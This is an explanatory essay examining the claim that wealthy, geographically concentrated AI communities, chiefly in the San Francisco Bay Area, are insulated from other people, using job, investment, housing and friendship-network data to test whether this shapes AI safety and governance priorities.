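# How the insulation of wealthy technology communities shapes AI governance and safety priorities

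## What does the claim of insulation say, and where did it come from?

Critics claim that the people who build, fund and study advanced artificial intelligence are insulated, meaning that they have little regular contact with people whose income, work, location or views differ from their own. Most people in the field, the critics say, live in a few AI hubs, metropolitan areas with an unusually large share of AI companies, workers and investment. The San Francisco Bay Area is by far the largest. The critics add that people in the field earn much more than most and spend their time largely with one another. As a result, the critics argue, they misjudge how AI affects everyone else, and governments and research funders adopt their misjudgments.

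Journalists have recently made versions of this complaint. Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley's tone-deaf take on the AI backlash will matter in 2026*, wrote that many Bay Area insiders find AI's advances close to miraculous and are frustrated by the public's skepticism, which they think is misguided. WIRED's *Silicon Valley Doesn't Get Why You Hate AI* has the same complaint in its title.

The priorities in dispute belong to two overlapping fields. AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious damage through malfunction, misuse or the pursuit of goals nobody intended. AI governance covers the laws, standards, company policies and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. In both fields, people argue over how to divide attention between existential risk and present harms. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's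 prospects. Present harms are damage AI already does, such as discrimination, fraud, deepfakes, lost work or the local effects of data centers. Critics usually speak on behalf of affected communities, people who live with AI's effects but have little part in building or governing it.

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by comparing causes, was an early and major source of money and staff for AI safety. Some of its members are longtermists, who hold that the effects of our actions on the long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics. On this view, extinction is especially bad because it would also prevent every later generation from existing. But the writer Ozy Brennan points out in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that people don't need to be longtermists to worry about a disaster that might happen within thirty years.

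### Four links

The argument runs through four links: concentration, contact, beliefs and influence. Each makes its own predictions and can fail without the others.

Concentration is the claim that a few places and a few people account for most AI work and wealth. If so, jobs, investment and headquarters should cluster more tightly than in comparable industries, and a small number of people should hold most of the gains. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, should be in or near the same few cities. Google DeepMind, based in London, is a partial exception, though London is also wealthy. Widely scattered jobs would count against the claim, as would clustering no tighter than in finance or film, because an ordinary degree of clustering could not explain anything peculiar to AI.

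Poverty is visible on the streets of San Francisco, so living there does not by itself cut anyone off from it. Supporting the contact link therefore requires separate evidence about AI workers' friends, spouses, housemates and neighbors, and about how often AI workers deal with, for example, call-center workers or people whom an algorithm turned down for a loan. If the link holds, AI workers should have narrower social circles than doctors or lawyers on similar pay. It fails if they mix about as much as other professionals, or if their families and home towns keep them in touch with people who live differently.

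The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff uses "insulation" in another sense. In Tech Policy Press' *Douglas Rushkoff on the escape fantasies of the tech billionaires*, he describes an "insulation equation": how much money a person needs to earn to escape the reality that earning it creates. Someone insulated in this way may know all about the harm but not suffer it. Meeting affected communities might remedy ignorance, but it would do much less about a person who understands the consequences and can afford to avoid them.

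The beliefs link is the hardest to test. It requires that insiders differ from outsiders in what they believe and worry about, and that insulation causes the difference. A survey gap would show only that the groups differ. If insulation is the cause, people's worries should shift after they join an AI hub, and insiders with many outside ties should think more like the public than insiders with few. But a selection effect could produce the same gap without changing anyone's views, if people who already hold those views are more likely to join. For example, a student in Ohio who already fears rogue AI may move to Berkeley for that reason. Financial interest could also explain the gap, since an employee with stock in a frontier lab has a motive to think well of its products. Or insiders may just know more about AI.

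Critics have blamed insulation both for complacent optimism about technology and for excessive fear of extinction. If insulation can produce either belief, the claim may fit any finding, so a fair test has to specify in advance which belief insulation should produce, and in whom.

Influence is the claim that insiders' beliefs shape research and law because insiders have money and position. Part of this is agenda-setting, which is influence over which problems people discuss and act on rather than how they decide them. A foundation that pays for most of the research on one danger sets an agenda even if no legislator votes the way it would like. If the claim is right, grants, hearings and bills should follow insiders' worries where these differ from the public's. Laws that pass despite insiders' united opposition would count against it, and so would a stalemate between insiders who lobby on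 opposite sides. Regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the policy meant to regulate it toward its own interests, is a different mechanism with similar results. A company that fights a costly rule may be protecting its profits, and would probably do the same if its executives lived far from any wealthy technology community.

The argument needs all four links to hold, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them. If each link had an 80 percent chance of being true and the links were independent, the whole argument would have about a 41 percent chance (0.8 to the fourth power). The links probably support one another to some extent, so the real figure should be higher. Still, concentration being easy to document is not enough reason to accept the conclusion.

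Some complaints against the industry would hold even if the claim of insulation failed. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) objects that the dominant vision of AI tends to concentrate power, resources and decision-making "in an engineering elite". That objection would apply even if the engineers had friends in every trade and county, because it concerns who decides, not what they know.

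### Three groups of insiders

At least three groups with different incentives are involved, though critics often write about them as a single "Silicon Valley" or "tech elite." Investors and executives own or run the companies. Lab employees build the models, and some earn million-dollar salaries. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, nonprofits, funders and lab staff who work mainly on severe risks from advanced AI. It overlaps with the lab workforce, but its nonprofits sell no models and depend on donors.

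People who share this milieu can still disagree enormously about regulation. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and, in Brennan's summary, holds people who push for delay responsible for the deaths of those AI could have saved. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher from the nonprofit side, thinks nobody yet knows how to build a general AI that would not wipe out humanity. He wants an indefinite pause in research and has backed the idea of an international treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that break it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, took a position between these two in 2023, when it asked all labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

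Investors disagree about the dangers of AI. In *AI’s ‘existential risks’ are all hype*, Roger McNamee (2026), who invested in Google and Facebook, dismisses the idea that rogue technology will kill us. He worries about errors, the deskilling of young people and, most of all, a financial bubble. One person proves little about a class, but McNamee does not fit the simple rule that rich insiders fear remote catastrophes and overlook present ones.

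Lab employees are harder to classify. The journalist Jasmine Sun reports from inside San Francisco's AI subcultures and found no single creed in them. In a podcast interview, *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (2026), she describes motives including real optimism for humanity, a conviction that technology follows a fixed course, fear of a "permanent underclass", and the hope of building humanity's worthy successor. Employees also break with their employers. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) lists an Anthropic researcher's high-profile resignation among the events that brought fears of losing control of AI into the national conversation.

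There is also evidence of common ground. In *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, Sun (2026) reports a "San Francisco consensus" about what AI will do to workers, shared by engineers, founders and venture capitalists, and by both "doomers" (people who expect AI to destroy humanity) and "accelerationists" (people who want it built as fast as possible). She writes that most people she knows in the industry think the median person is "screwed" and have no idea what to do about it. This is one well-placed reporter's impression, not a survey finding. Insulation would lead one to expect a shared outlook across rival camps, but this outlook is a worry about ordinary workers, which the cruder versions of the claim say insiders do not have.

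The groups also meet socially. Marketplace covered a San Francisco picnic in October 2026 where people from AI startups, big technology companies, research nonprofits and activist groups traded ideas for preventing an AI catastrophe. Critics can easily treat these people as one group because they can differ sharply over policy and still talk to each other.

### The Californian Ideology

The argument is about thirty years old and began with the internet. In *The Californian Ideology*, Barbrook and Cameron (1995) described what they saw as an emerging orthodoxy, a mix of cybernetics, free-market economics and counterculture libertarianism that magazines such as Wired promoted. The two media theorists, from the University of Westminster in London, explained its appeal by the position of the people who held it, a "virtual class" of engineers, programmers and other skilled workers who had good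 pay and a lot of freedom at work but no guarantee of continued employment. These workers could enjoy both the independence of the hippie and the rewards of the market. The mix depended on technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along its own path regardless of politics.

Barbrook and Cameron had two main objections. The first was that an anti-government creed made little sense on the West Coast, which owed its irrigation, highways, universities and much of its electronics industry to public money. The second, where the idea of insulation appears, was that well-off families could play at being cyberpunks online "without having to meet any of their impoverished neighbours", while telephone companies bypassed poor districts. In the same essay, they read artificial intelligence as a wish for a Golem, a strong and loyal slave.

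The essay is weak evidence because it relies on interpretations of magazines, novels and political speeches, with no interviews or surveys of engineers. Wired's publisher, Louis Rossetto, replied that it showed ignorance of economics and that European state planning had a poor record in technology. *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology* (Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider, 2023) calls "Californian Ideology" a buzzword that critics of the industry have used for almost 30 years.

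### Technolibertarianism

The writer Paulina Borsook described all four links in a few paragraphs of *Cyber selfish* (Borsook, 1996). She had grown up in Pasadena among the children of government-funded scientists who were grateful for public money, and was shocked to find their successors in Silicon Valley "ravingly anti-government". She argued that their libertarianism would matter because techno-libertarians controlled a huge amount of money, that the money was "insulated against the world", and that they would come to shape public policy. Her example was a friend with an internet advertising business who thought the economy was in good shape because no one she knew was struggling. When the friend advertised for an office manager, she was surprised by how many applicants had advanced degrees and impressive careers. The anecdote illustrates the beliefs link and shows how outside contact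 can correct a mistaken belief.

Borsook extended the argument in a book, *Cyberselfish* (2000). In a passage reproduced in Mars Hill Audio's *The libertarian spawning ground of tech bros*, she describes her method as going to conferences and trade shows, making friends with "computerists", eavesdropping and reading. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The cyberfuture may not compute*, she concluded that the mindset was so pervasive that many who held it did not know they did.

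That finding is convenient because it lets Borsook count people who deny the belief as believers. Brian Doherty made this point in *Cybersilly*, a hostile review in the libertarian magazine Reason, and added that Borsook's book concedes that political scientists had found internet users voting much like everyone else. Doherty also checked her charge that the technology world was unusually stingy. In the survey she relied on, 83 percent of Silicon Valley households gave to charity, compared with 69 percent nationally, and adults there volunteered at the national rate of 49 percent. Those figures cover everyone in the region, not only technology workers, so they don't disprove the charge, but they do remove most of the support for it.

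Borsook later took a more careful position. In Heise's interview *The religion of technolibertarianism*, she called technolibertarianism closer to a religion than a political movement. She said it shaped how people in high tech framed issues but did not predict how they would vote. She thought the danger came from outsiders who took these people for philosopher-princes.

### TESCREAL

By the mid-2010s critics had turned from the industry's optimism to its fears. Kate Crawford, who studies AI's social effects, connected those fears to wealth in a New York Times opinion piece, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. In lines that Boing Boing quoted, Crawford said the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men", for whom the biggest threat might be an artificial apex predator. She wrote that "the threats are here" for people who already faced marginalization or bias.

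In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres proposed the name TESCREAL for the beliefs behind both the hopes and the fears about AI. It stands for transhumanism (the radical enhancement of human beings), extropianism and cosmism (space settlement and new kinds of posthuman mind), singularitarianism (the expectation of superhuman machine intelligence fairly soon), rationalism (a community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning), effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argued that all these movements look forward to abundance, immortality and a civilization among the stars, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad human-level ability or better, is the most direct way there. Accelerationists expect AGI to bring about this future and doomers fear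 it will backfire, but both start from the same hope. Torres acknowledged that profit also drives companies such as Microsoft and Google.

Gebru and Torres trace the goal of AGI to Anglo-American eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children. In the abstract on DAIR's page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that AGI's builders use the language of safety to evade accountability. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes their evidence as leading figures' own writings, investigative reporting on money and projects, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. This evidence can show that prominent people share ideas and donors, but not how many engineers hold those ideas, and Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone who works toward AGI does. Their explanation also differs from the claim of insulation because it relies much more on a lineage of ideas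 and billionaires' money than on a lack of outside contact.

The main objection is that the label lumps together people who disagree. Torres's own definitions leave room for this objection. At one point a "TESCREAList" is someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later it is anyone with links to more than one of its parts. Brennan, writing in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, replies that an effective altruist can worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and that Torres treats the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone in it. The label is also a poor guide to people's policy views. Torres favors a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and is much closer on that question to Yudkowsky than Yudkowsky is to Andreessen.

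However, Brennan concedes to the critics that Andreessen and Yudkowsky both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is among the technologies that matter most, and that humanity's descendants should spread through space. People who mostly talk to others with the same outlook easily stop noticing that such assumptions are controversial. Brennan compares Andreessen and Yudkowsky to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant. Borsook reached a similar view in 2001, describing a shared way of framing issues that does not determine how anyone votes. TESCREAL is therefore a poor guide to who will support a given bill. The label may be more useful for explaining which issues get attention, because a legislator who hears only from Andreessen and Yudkowsky will hear two opposite opinions about superintelligence and possibly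 nothing about software that screens tenants.

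## How concentrated are AI's jobs, companies and wealth?

Concentration is the easiest of the four links to measure, because public agencies count jobs and companies have to disclose their finances before they go public. In *Mapping the AI economy* (2025), the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, scored 195 American metropolitan areas on 14 measures of talent, innovation and adoption (how far local employers use AI) and sorted them into six tiers. Only San Francisco and San Jose, the two main metropolitan areas of the Bay Area, reached the top tier. Another 28 areas, including New York, Boston and Seattle, formed the second. The two lowest tiers contained 122 areas.

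The best-known results come from job postings. The Bay Area had 13 percent of US postings that asked for AI skills. The 30 areas in Brookings' top two tiers had 67 percent, according to Starner in *AI & the Workforce*. *Dallas-Fort Worth Metro Named 'AI Star Hub' in Brookings Report*, from Dallas Innovates, specifies that the 67 percent is a share of postings in the areas Brookings studied, so the national share may be a little lower. Seattle had 7 percent, according to CBS News, which used figures from Lightcast, a company that collects job postings.

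Brookings' earlier study, *The geography of AI* (2021), relied much more on research and company formation. Its seven measures included federal contracts, conference papers, patents and startups, as well as job postings and workers' online profiles. The Bay Area and 13 "early adopter" areas accounted for over half of this activity, and the Bay Area led on five of the seven measures. The two studies don't establish a trend, because Brookings changed both the measures and the groups of cities.

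### Why the measures differ

Each measure captures a different kind of AI work. Papers and federal contracts mainly show where universities do AI research, and in 2021 Brookings found 21 areas whose AI standing depended largely on federal research money. Startup counts show where founders and investors are. Job postings show where any employer wants AI skills, which could be a hospital or an insurer.

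Definitions of an AI worker also vary widely. Starner cites a Lightcast count of more than 600,000 workers with AI skills in California alone, while the property firm CBRE, in *Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (2026), counted only 751,000 AI workers in the United States and Canada together. A broad definition includes marketing and human resources staff who need some AI skills, which makes AI jobs look more dispersed because such staff work nearly everywhere.

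Frontier labs account for a very small share of jobs. Anthropic had around 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). Even if all of them worked in North America, they would make up 0.7 percent of CBRE's total. But the claim of insulation is largely about the labs' employees, who decide how the most capable models behave, and the labs' investors, so the location of labs and money matters more for testing it than the location of the typical AI job.

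### The Bay Area's location quotient

A large city has a large share of almost every kind of job, so its raw share of AI work makes it look more specialized in AI than it is. Economists correct for size with a location quotient, which is a region's share of an industry's jobs divided by its share of all jobs. A quotient of 1 means the region has as much of the industry as expected for its size.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *All Employees* (2026), put payroll employment in the San Francisco metropolitan area at 2,426,100 in December 2025, and its series for San Jose adds 1,165,000. Together, the two areas have about 3.59 million jobs, or 2.26 percent of the roughly 159 million nationwide. The Bay Area's 13 percent share of AI postings is about 5.8 times its share of all jobs, a ratio known as the location quotient. An error of a million or two in the national total would hardly change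 that ratio.

This calculation mixes advertisements with jobs, and Bay Area employers may advertise more for each job they fill. CBRE's figures avoid the problem because they count workers. They show 98,699 AI workers in the Bay Area in June 2026, and 37 percent of US AI jobs in the Bay Area, New York, Seattle and Washington together. The counts for those four areas add up to 241,754, which implies about 653,000 AI jobs nationwide. The Bay Area's share would then be about 15 percent and its quotient about 6.7. Bay Area Metro's *Bay Area leads AI careers* summarizes a study by the website CoworkingCafe that also put AI work in San Jose at more than six times the national average.

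Quotients for whole states are much lower. They can be calculated by dividing AI's share of a state's job postings by its share of national postings. *AI Jobs Grow Beyond Established Hubs*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports University of Maryland figures for 2023 of 1.07 percent in California and 0.56 percent nationally, a quotient of 1.9. Washington, D.C., had the country's highest share in Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index*, at 4.46 percent against 2.6 percent nationally, a quotient of 1.7. Georgia, the leading state in the Southeast, had a share of 2.93 percent against 3 percent nationally in the Atlanta Fed's *The Geography of AI Demand in the Southeast* (2026), a quotient of almost exactly 1. California's figure is diluted because it includes places outside the Bay Area's AI industry, such as the Central Valley and the far north.

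A quotient of nearly six is high, but probably not unique to AI. In *New data shows that without intervention, generative AI jobs will continue to cluster*, Brookings compared AI's geography to that of the personal computer, the early internet and social media. It also cited the Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that most disruptive technologies of the past 20 years stayed highly concentrated in the places that pioneered them. On jobs alone, AI looks like a normal digital industry. If its developers are more cut off than earlier programmers were, job clustering can't be the whole reason.

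### Jobs are spreading but frontier labs are not

University of Maryland researchers used a language model to identify job postings that required AI skills, then compared 2018 with 2023. California's share of these postings nationwide fell from 26 to 19 percent, and Washington state's from 13 to 5 percent. The share of Maryland, Virginia and Washington, D.C., rose from 7 to 13 percent, which the researchers attributed to the federal government's adoption of AI and hiring by its suppliers. Texas, Florida and the Midwest also gained.

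This drift appears to have continued, based on CBRE's figures. The Bay Area added more than 20,000 AI jobs in the year to June 2026, an increase of just over a quarter, while AI employment across the United States and Canada grew by 45 percent. If the increase was close to 20,000, the Bay Area's share of the two countries' AI workers fell from about 15 to 13 percent.

Descriptions of how far AI work has spread differ partly in emphasis. Mark Muro, who worked on the 2025 Brookings study, told Starner that there was "significant dispersion" into new areas, and Pittsburgh, Detroit, Madison and Huntsville all scored in the top quarter on at least two of the three categories. The study's own summary describes "only modest diffusion" beyond the main centers. Both descriptions are consistent with the industry reaching more large cities but having very little presence in most rural counties, a pattern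 the Atlanta Fed found across the Southeast.

Work on the newest technology has been slower to spread beyond the main hubs. Brookings found that in the year to July 2023, the Bay Area had nearly a quarter of postings for generative AI jobs, and ten metropolitan areas had over 60 percent. That was soon after ChatGPT appeared, when generative AI was still a specialty. Firms anywhere can now adapt an existing model cheaply, but training one from scratch takes a great deal of money and computing power, and people who have done it before. Brookings expected that, because of these requirements, large models would still be built in only a few hubs.

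OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, where OpenAI occupies roughly a million square feet in Mission Bay, according to REI INK's *San Francisco, California*. Google and Meta are headquartered about an hour's drive south. CBRE calculated that AI companies have leased nearly 11 million square feet of offices in San Francisco since 2019, more than the roughly 9.4 million in Manhattan, Boston and Seattle combined. Outside the US, Google DeepMind is in London, Mistral is in Paris, and leading Chinese developers are in Hangzhou and Beijing. People in those cities may well be insulated too, but a theory about San Francisco can't explain their beliefs.

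The industry is building its physical facilities away from its main hubs. Starner lists a Microsoft data center complex in southeast Wisconsin costing more than $3 billion and a $15 billion commitment by Amazon in northwest Indiana. The companies' executives and most senior researchers do not live near these sites, as local residents do.

### Why industries cluster

The political economist AnnaLee Saxenian's influential *Regional Advantage* (1994) compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology corridor outside Boston. Route 128's large firms did most things in-house and had little to do with other firms. Silicon Valley had many specialized firms that worked with one another and with nearby universities, and its engineers often changed employers, taking what they had learned with them. Saxenian argued that this helped the region adapt when technology changed, despite its rising costs.

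Clustering has practical benefits. A startup can hire experienced people within weeks, and an engineer whose company fails can find another job without moving. Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, keep supplying graduates. Movement between companies probably helps good safety techniques spread between labs, but it also creates the social ties that critics worry about.

Saxenian's later book, *The New Argonauts* (2006), describes a less closed Silicon Valley, where immigrant engineers built businesses linking it with Taiwan, India, China and Israel. Those links are mostly to other engineers and investors, so a founder who knows many chip designers in Taiwan may still not know any delivery drivers in Oakland.

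Brookings wants AI work to spread to more of the country. Its researchers worry that concentrating it in a few places wastes talent, leaves promising research undeveloped and makes the country adopt AI too slowly. These are arguments about growth, and they don't depend on whether AI engineers are insulated from the rest of the country.

### Investment and lab valuations

Money is far more concentrated than jobs. *资本即产能* (虎嗅网 [Huxiu], 2026), a Chinese business article citing the data firm PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association, reports that venture investors put $267 billion into US companies in the first quarter of 2026, and that 73 percent of it went to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Waymo and Databricks in five deals. At least four of these companies are in the Bay Area. In the first half of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic took 43 percent of venture funding worldwide. The article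 gets the size of SpaceX's stock market listing badly wrong, so its details need some care, but its total for US venture funding through September matches the $515.8 billion in *Global VC Hits $698B Through Q3* (Dominguez, 2026), which reports that 82.7 percent of that sum went to AI companies.

The pattern loosened a little in the third quarter. Huxiu counted no new giant rounds for the labs but a record 27 rounds of at least a billion dollars, many of them for data centers, chips and electricity. San Francisco companies also spend much of the money they raise on computing outside the city, so venture totals overstate how much economic activity happens in the Bay Area. The totals are a better guide to where people decide how to spend the money.

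Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion at the end of March, when it raised $122 billion, and Anthropic at $965 billion in May. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion. That was the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares sold at $83 in the offering, opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17.

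Reports of the company's value that day differ. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, put it at $1.5 trillion at the offer price, while Cameron put it at $1.27 trillion at the higher closing price. These figures imply about 18 billion and 13 billion shares. The larger count probably includes options and other stock that the company has promised but not yet issued.

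### What employees own

Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator makes it possible to estimate its employees' wealth. Cameron reports that they held around 1.8 billion stock options, which let them buy shares at an average of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other stock awards. At the offer price, each option was worth about $80, so the options were worth about $144 billion and the other awards about $91 billion. The total of about $235 billion is close to Fore's figure of $232 billion, which averages roughly $44 million for each of the 5,300 employees.

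A typical employee has much less than that. The website Hill.com, which Cameron cites, estimated that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million each and 600 early employees have more than $100 million each. If all 2,800 still work there, they make up just over half of the staff, and the median holding would be a little above $10 million. That is about a quarter of the average, but nearly everyone at the company still became a millionaire on paper. The seven cofounders have around $20 billion each.

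Most of this wealth is not yet cash. Fore writes that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day and another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 earnings. According to Huxiu, OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027. But ARY News' *AI gold rush upends San Francisco housing market* reported that more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees had already sold shares by June. The research firm Sacra estimated that the two companies' listings could create more than 16,000 millionaires.

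AI does stand out from earlier booms in the scale of its wealth. *The 'AI Elite' Are Making Even Six-Figure-Earning SF Tech Workers Feel Priced…* (Maxwell, 2026) cites remarks from The New York Times in which San Francisco's chief economist, Ted Egan, called that scale unprecedented. Uber was worth about $82 billion when it went public in 2019, and Egan noted that estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic were more than ten times higher.

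Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Anthropic's cofounders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which could come to more than $100 billion and would greatly increase philanthropic funding for causes such as AI safety. The pledge suggests they know about the problem, but it leaves them in control of a very large sum, which is closer to insulation in Rushkoff's sense than to ignorance.

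### Rents and house prices

Median asking rents rose 6.3 percent in San Francisco and 6.2 percent in San Jose in the year to October 2026, while rents nationally were nearly flat, according to La Vie Zine's *AI wealth is already changing San Francisco's housing market* (2026), a reprint of a Yahoo Finance article. Maxwell reports that by June a one-bedroom apartment in San Francisco cost about $4,000 a month and the median home cost more than $1.7 million.

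Down payments are better evidence of who is buying. In San Francisco, San Mateo and Santa Clara counties, where AI companies cluster, the median buyer now puts down 25 percent of the price, up from 20 or 21 percent between 2020 and 2022. An extra five percentage points on the region's $1.33 million median home is about $66,500. The median down payment stayed at 20 percent in nearby counties with fewer AI employers, which serve as a rough control group because they had the same mortgage rates.

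The comparison doesn't establish the cause. The Close's *San Francisco Home Prices Surge as AI Wealth Intensifies Bidding* notes that a related Realtor.com analysis of luxury homes covered only conventional mortgages on primary residences. The analysis excluded cash purchases, which the richest buyers presumably favor, and could not trace any down payment to AI stock. Michigan Public's *AI wealth is creating a 'mansion shortage'* (2026) reports that technology companies have also been calling staff back to their offices, which would raise housing demand even without new fortunes.

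A larger effect may still be coming. In August, Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by the property company Redfin that current and former OpenAI and Anthropic employees could have about $198 billion in equity after tax. That would equal nearly a third of the value of all housing in the San Francisco metropolitan area. These employees won't spend all of it on housing, and many already own homes.

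The boom has not benefited the whole region. Payroll employment in the San Francisco metropolitan area grew only 0.3 percent in the year to September 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *San Francisco-Oakland-Fremont, CA Economy at a Glance*. CBRE found that the Bay Area's total technology workforce had shrunk by 6 percent since 2022. *AI is quietly splitting the housing market in two* (Angelo, 2026) reported that luxury homes had gained 13 percent in value while cheaper ones had lost value. AI workers therefore live near many people who have not benefited from the boom, including engineers who have lost their jobs.

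Some of those neighbors are leaving. Maxwell describes a couple, Katrine Razniak and Adam Woodbury, who looked at about 30 apartments without getting one, despite a joint income well into six figures. Razniak stayed in a shared apartment in Haight-Ashbury. Woodbury moved to Lake Tahoe, feeling "not good enough to live here anymore" without a job at an AI company. People on ordinary wages face the same rents with much less money, and each household that leaves makes it slightly more likely that AI researchers will live next door to each other.

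## How much contact do AI developers have with people outside their circle?

AI developers live near many people who earn far less than they do, but they may not know any of them, so counting neighbors gives only a rough idea of contact. Hoodline's *New Map Exposes Bay Area Blocks Where Money Mixes* (2026) describes one such count, in which the San Francisco Chronicle scored about 1,800 Bay Area census tracts by Shannon entropy. This measure is highest when every income group is equally large. Some dense city tracts were surprisingly balanced, while large stretches of suburbia were almost entirely high-income or almost entirely low-income.

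To find out who knows whom, researchers usually have to ask. In one survey method, the position generator, respondents say whether they know anyone in each occupation on a list. Brookings' *How We Rise* instead used interviews to map more than 30,000 connections of 254 people in San Francisco, Washington and Racine, Wisconsin, in mid-2020. It found the least racially uniform networks in San Francisco, but its sample of 96 people there was too small to support conclusions about any one industry.

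### Exposure and friending bias

*Social capital I* (Chetty, Jackson and colleagues, 2022), the largest study of friendship across income lines, covers 72.2 million American Facebook users aged 25 to 44 and draws on 21 billion friendships. It estimates each user's socioeconomic status from details such as education and neighborhood income, then divides users at the national median. For simplicity, this section calls the two halves higher-income and lower-income.

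The main measure, economic connectedness, is the share of lower-income people's friends who are higher-income, divided by 50 percent. A score of 1 means that half of lower-income people's friends are higher-income. The national average is 0.776.

In the companion paper, *Social capital II* (2022), the same team separated two reasons for a low score. Exposure is the share of higher-income people in the groups someone belongs to, such as a school, workplace or neighborhood, multiplied by two. Friending bias is the extent to which someone befriends higher-income people less often than their share of the group would predict. It is a statistical term and does not imply snobbery. A school that teaches richer students in separate classes will have friending bias even if everyone is friendly. Opportunity Insights' *Social Capital Atlas How-To Guide* (2022) gives the rule that connects the three quantities:

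economic connectedness = exposure × (1 − friending bias)

The table applies this rule to two invented towns. Each has 1,000 residents, and each resident has 100 friends, all in the same town.

| Invented figures | Mixed town | Rich town |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-income residents | 500 | 800 |
| Lower-income residents | 500 | 200 |
| Exposure | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Friending bias | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Economic connectedness | 0.8 | 1.28 |
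| Higher-income friends of each lower-income resident | 40 | 64 |
| Lower-income friends of each higher-income resident | 40 | 16 |

The rich town has the better score, yet its higher-income residents have far fewer lower-income friends. Its 200 lower-income residents have 64 higher-income friends each, for a total of 12,800 friendships, so the 800 higher-income residents have an average of 16 lower-income friends each. Chetty and his colleagues measured economic connectedness from the lower-income side because they wanted to know what helps poor children earn more as adults. The claim of insulation is about the higher-income side, where a place with a good score can still do badly.

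Nationally, 70.6 percent of higher-income people's friends are also higher-income. The pattern is strongest at the top. Through most of the income range, people who rank ten percentiles higher have friends who rank about four percentiles higher on average, but within the top tenth the friends rank almost ten percentiles higher. Nearly all frontier lab employees are in that top tenth, so a narrow circle would be normal at their income in any industry.

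Exposure and friending bias each account for about half of the gap between lower- and higher-income people in the share of their friends who have higher incomes. Friending bias among lower-income people is greatest in neighborhoods, at 0.17, and smallest in religious groups, at −0.03, where they befriend higher-income members slightly more often than those members' share of the group would predict. People with the lowest status make about four times as large a share of their friends near home as people with the highest status do. Richer people make many more of their friends at college, so an engineer's address is a poor guide to who their friends are.

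### High scores around San Francisco

The Bay Area's scores for economic connectedness, a measure of friendship between lower-income and higher-income people, appear to contradict the claim of insulation. Stacker's *Counties where children have the best opportunity for economic mobility in California* (2024) ranks San Francisco first of 57 counties, at 1.31. San Mateo and Santa Clara, the counties of Silicon Valley, tie for second at 1.16. All three are in the top tenth of American counties, which Chetty and colleagues put at 1.05 or higher. In San Francisco, about 66 of every 100 friends of a lower-income resident are higher-income, compared with 39 nationally. Benzow, an analyst at the Economic Innovation Group, found that the ten ZIP codes with the highest scores in the country are all in the Silicon Valley area.

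This is probably largely because many higher-income people live in San Francisco, as in the invented rich town. Unless the city's friending bias is negative, at least 66 percent of the people in its lower-income residents' groups must be above the national median. Benzow gives a similar explanation for a ZIP code covering parts of Nob Hill and Chinatown, where white residents earn $102,500 per head and Asian residents $33,900. The ZIP code ranks among the country's distressed areas but scores 1.4, probably because high earners live throughout that part of the city. Matthew Jackson, who co-wrote the Facebook study, told NBC Bay Area that a city's average income is among the most reliable predictors of its score.

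However, wealth doesn't guarantee a high score. Marin County, across the Golden Gate Bridge, has a higher median household income than San Francisco but scores only 0.81, barely above the national average. Alameda County, which includes Oakland and Berkeley, scores 0.92. San Francisco's lower-income residents seem to have unusually good access to richer friends, which is evidence against the idea that the two groups never meet.

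None of these figures is about AI developers, and no one has published a measurement of how much contact they have with people outside their circle. Chetty and colleagues had too little data to give reliable figures for individual employers, and their data are from May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released. They also split people at the national median, so a schoolteacher and a lab employee with $10 million in stock can fall in the same half.

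A position-generator survey, which asks people whom they know in various occupations, could supply the missing data at low cost. By a common estimate, American adults know around 600 people each, and about 2.8 million of the country's roughly 340 million residents are customer service representatives. An engineer who mixed at random would know about five of them. Nobody mixes at random, so it would be more useful to compare engineers with doctors and lawyers on similar pay.

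### Reporting from inside the AI scene

Without measurements, the best evidence comes from reporters, and Jasmine Sun has had some of the closest access. Sun writes in *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* (2026) that her New York Times essay on AI and work took two and a half months and more than 50 interviews with technical researchers, economists, policy experts and policymakers. She also told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that she had hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier labs, including friends, acquaintances and strangers.

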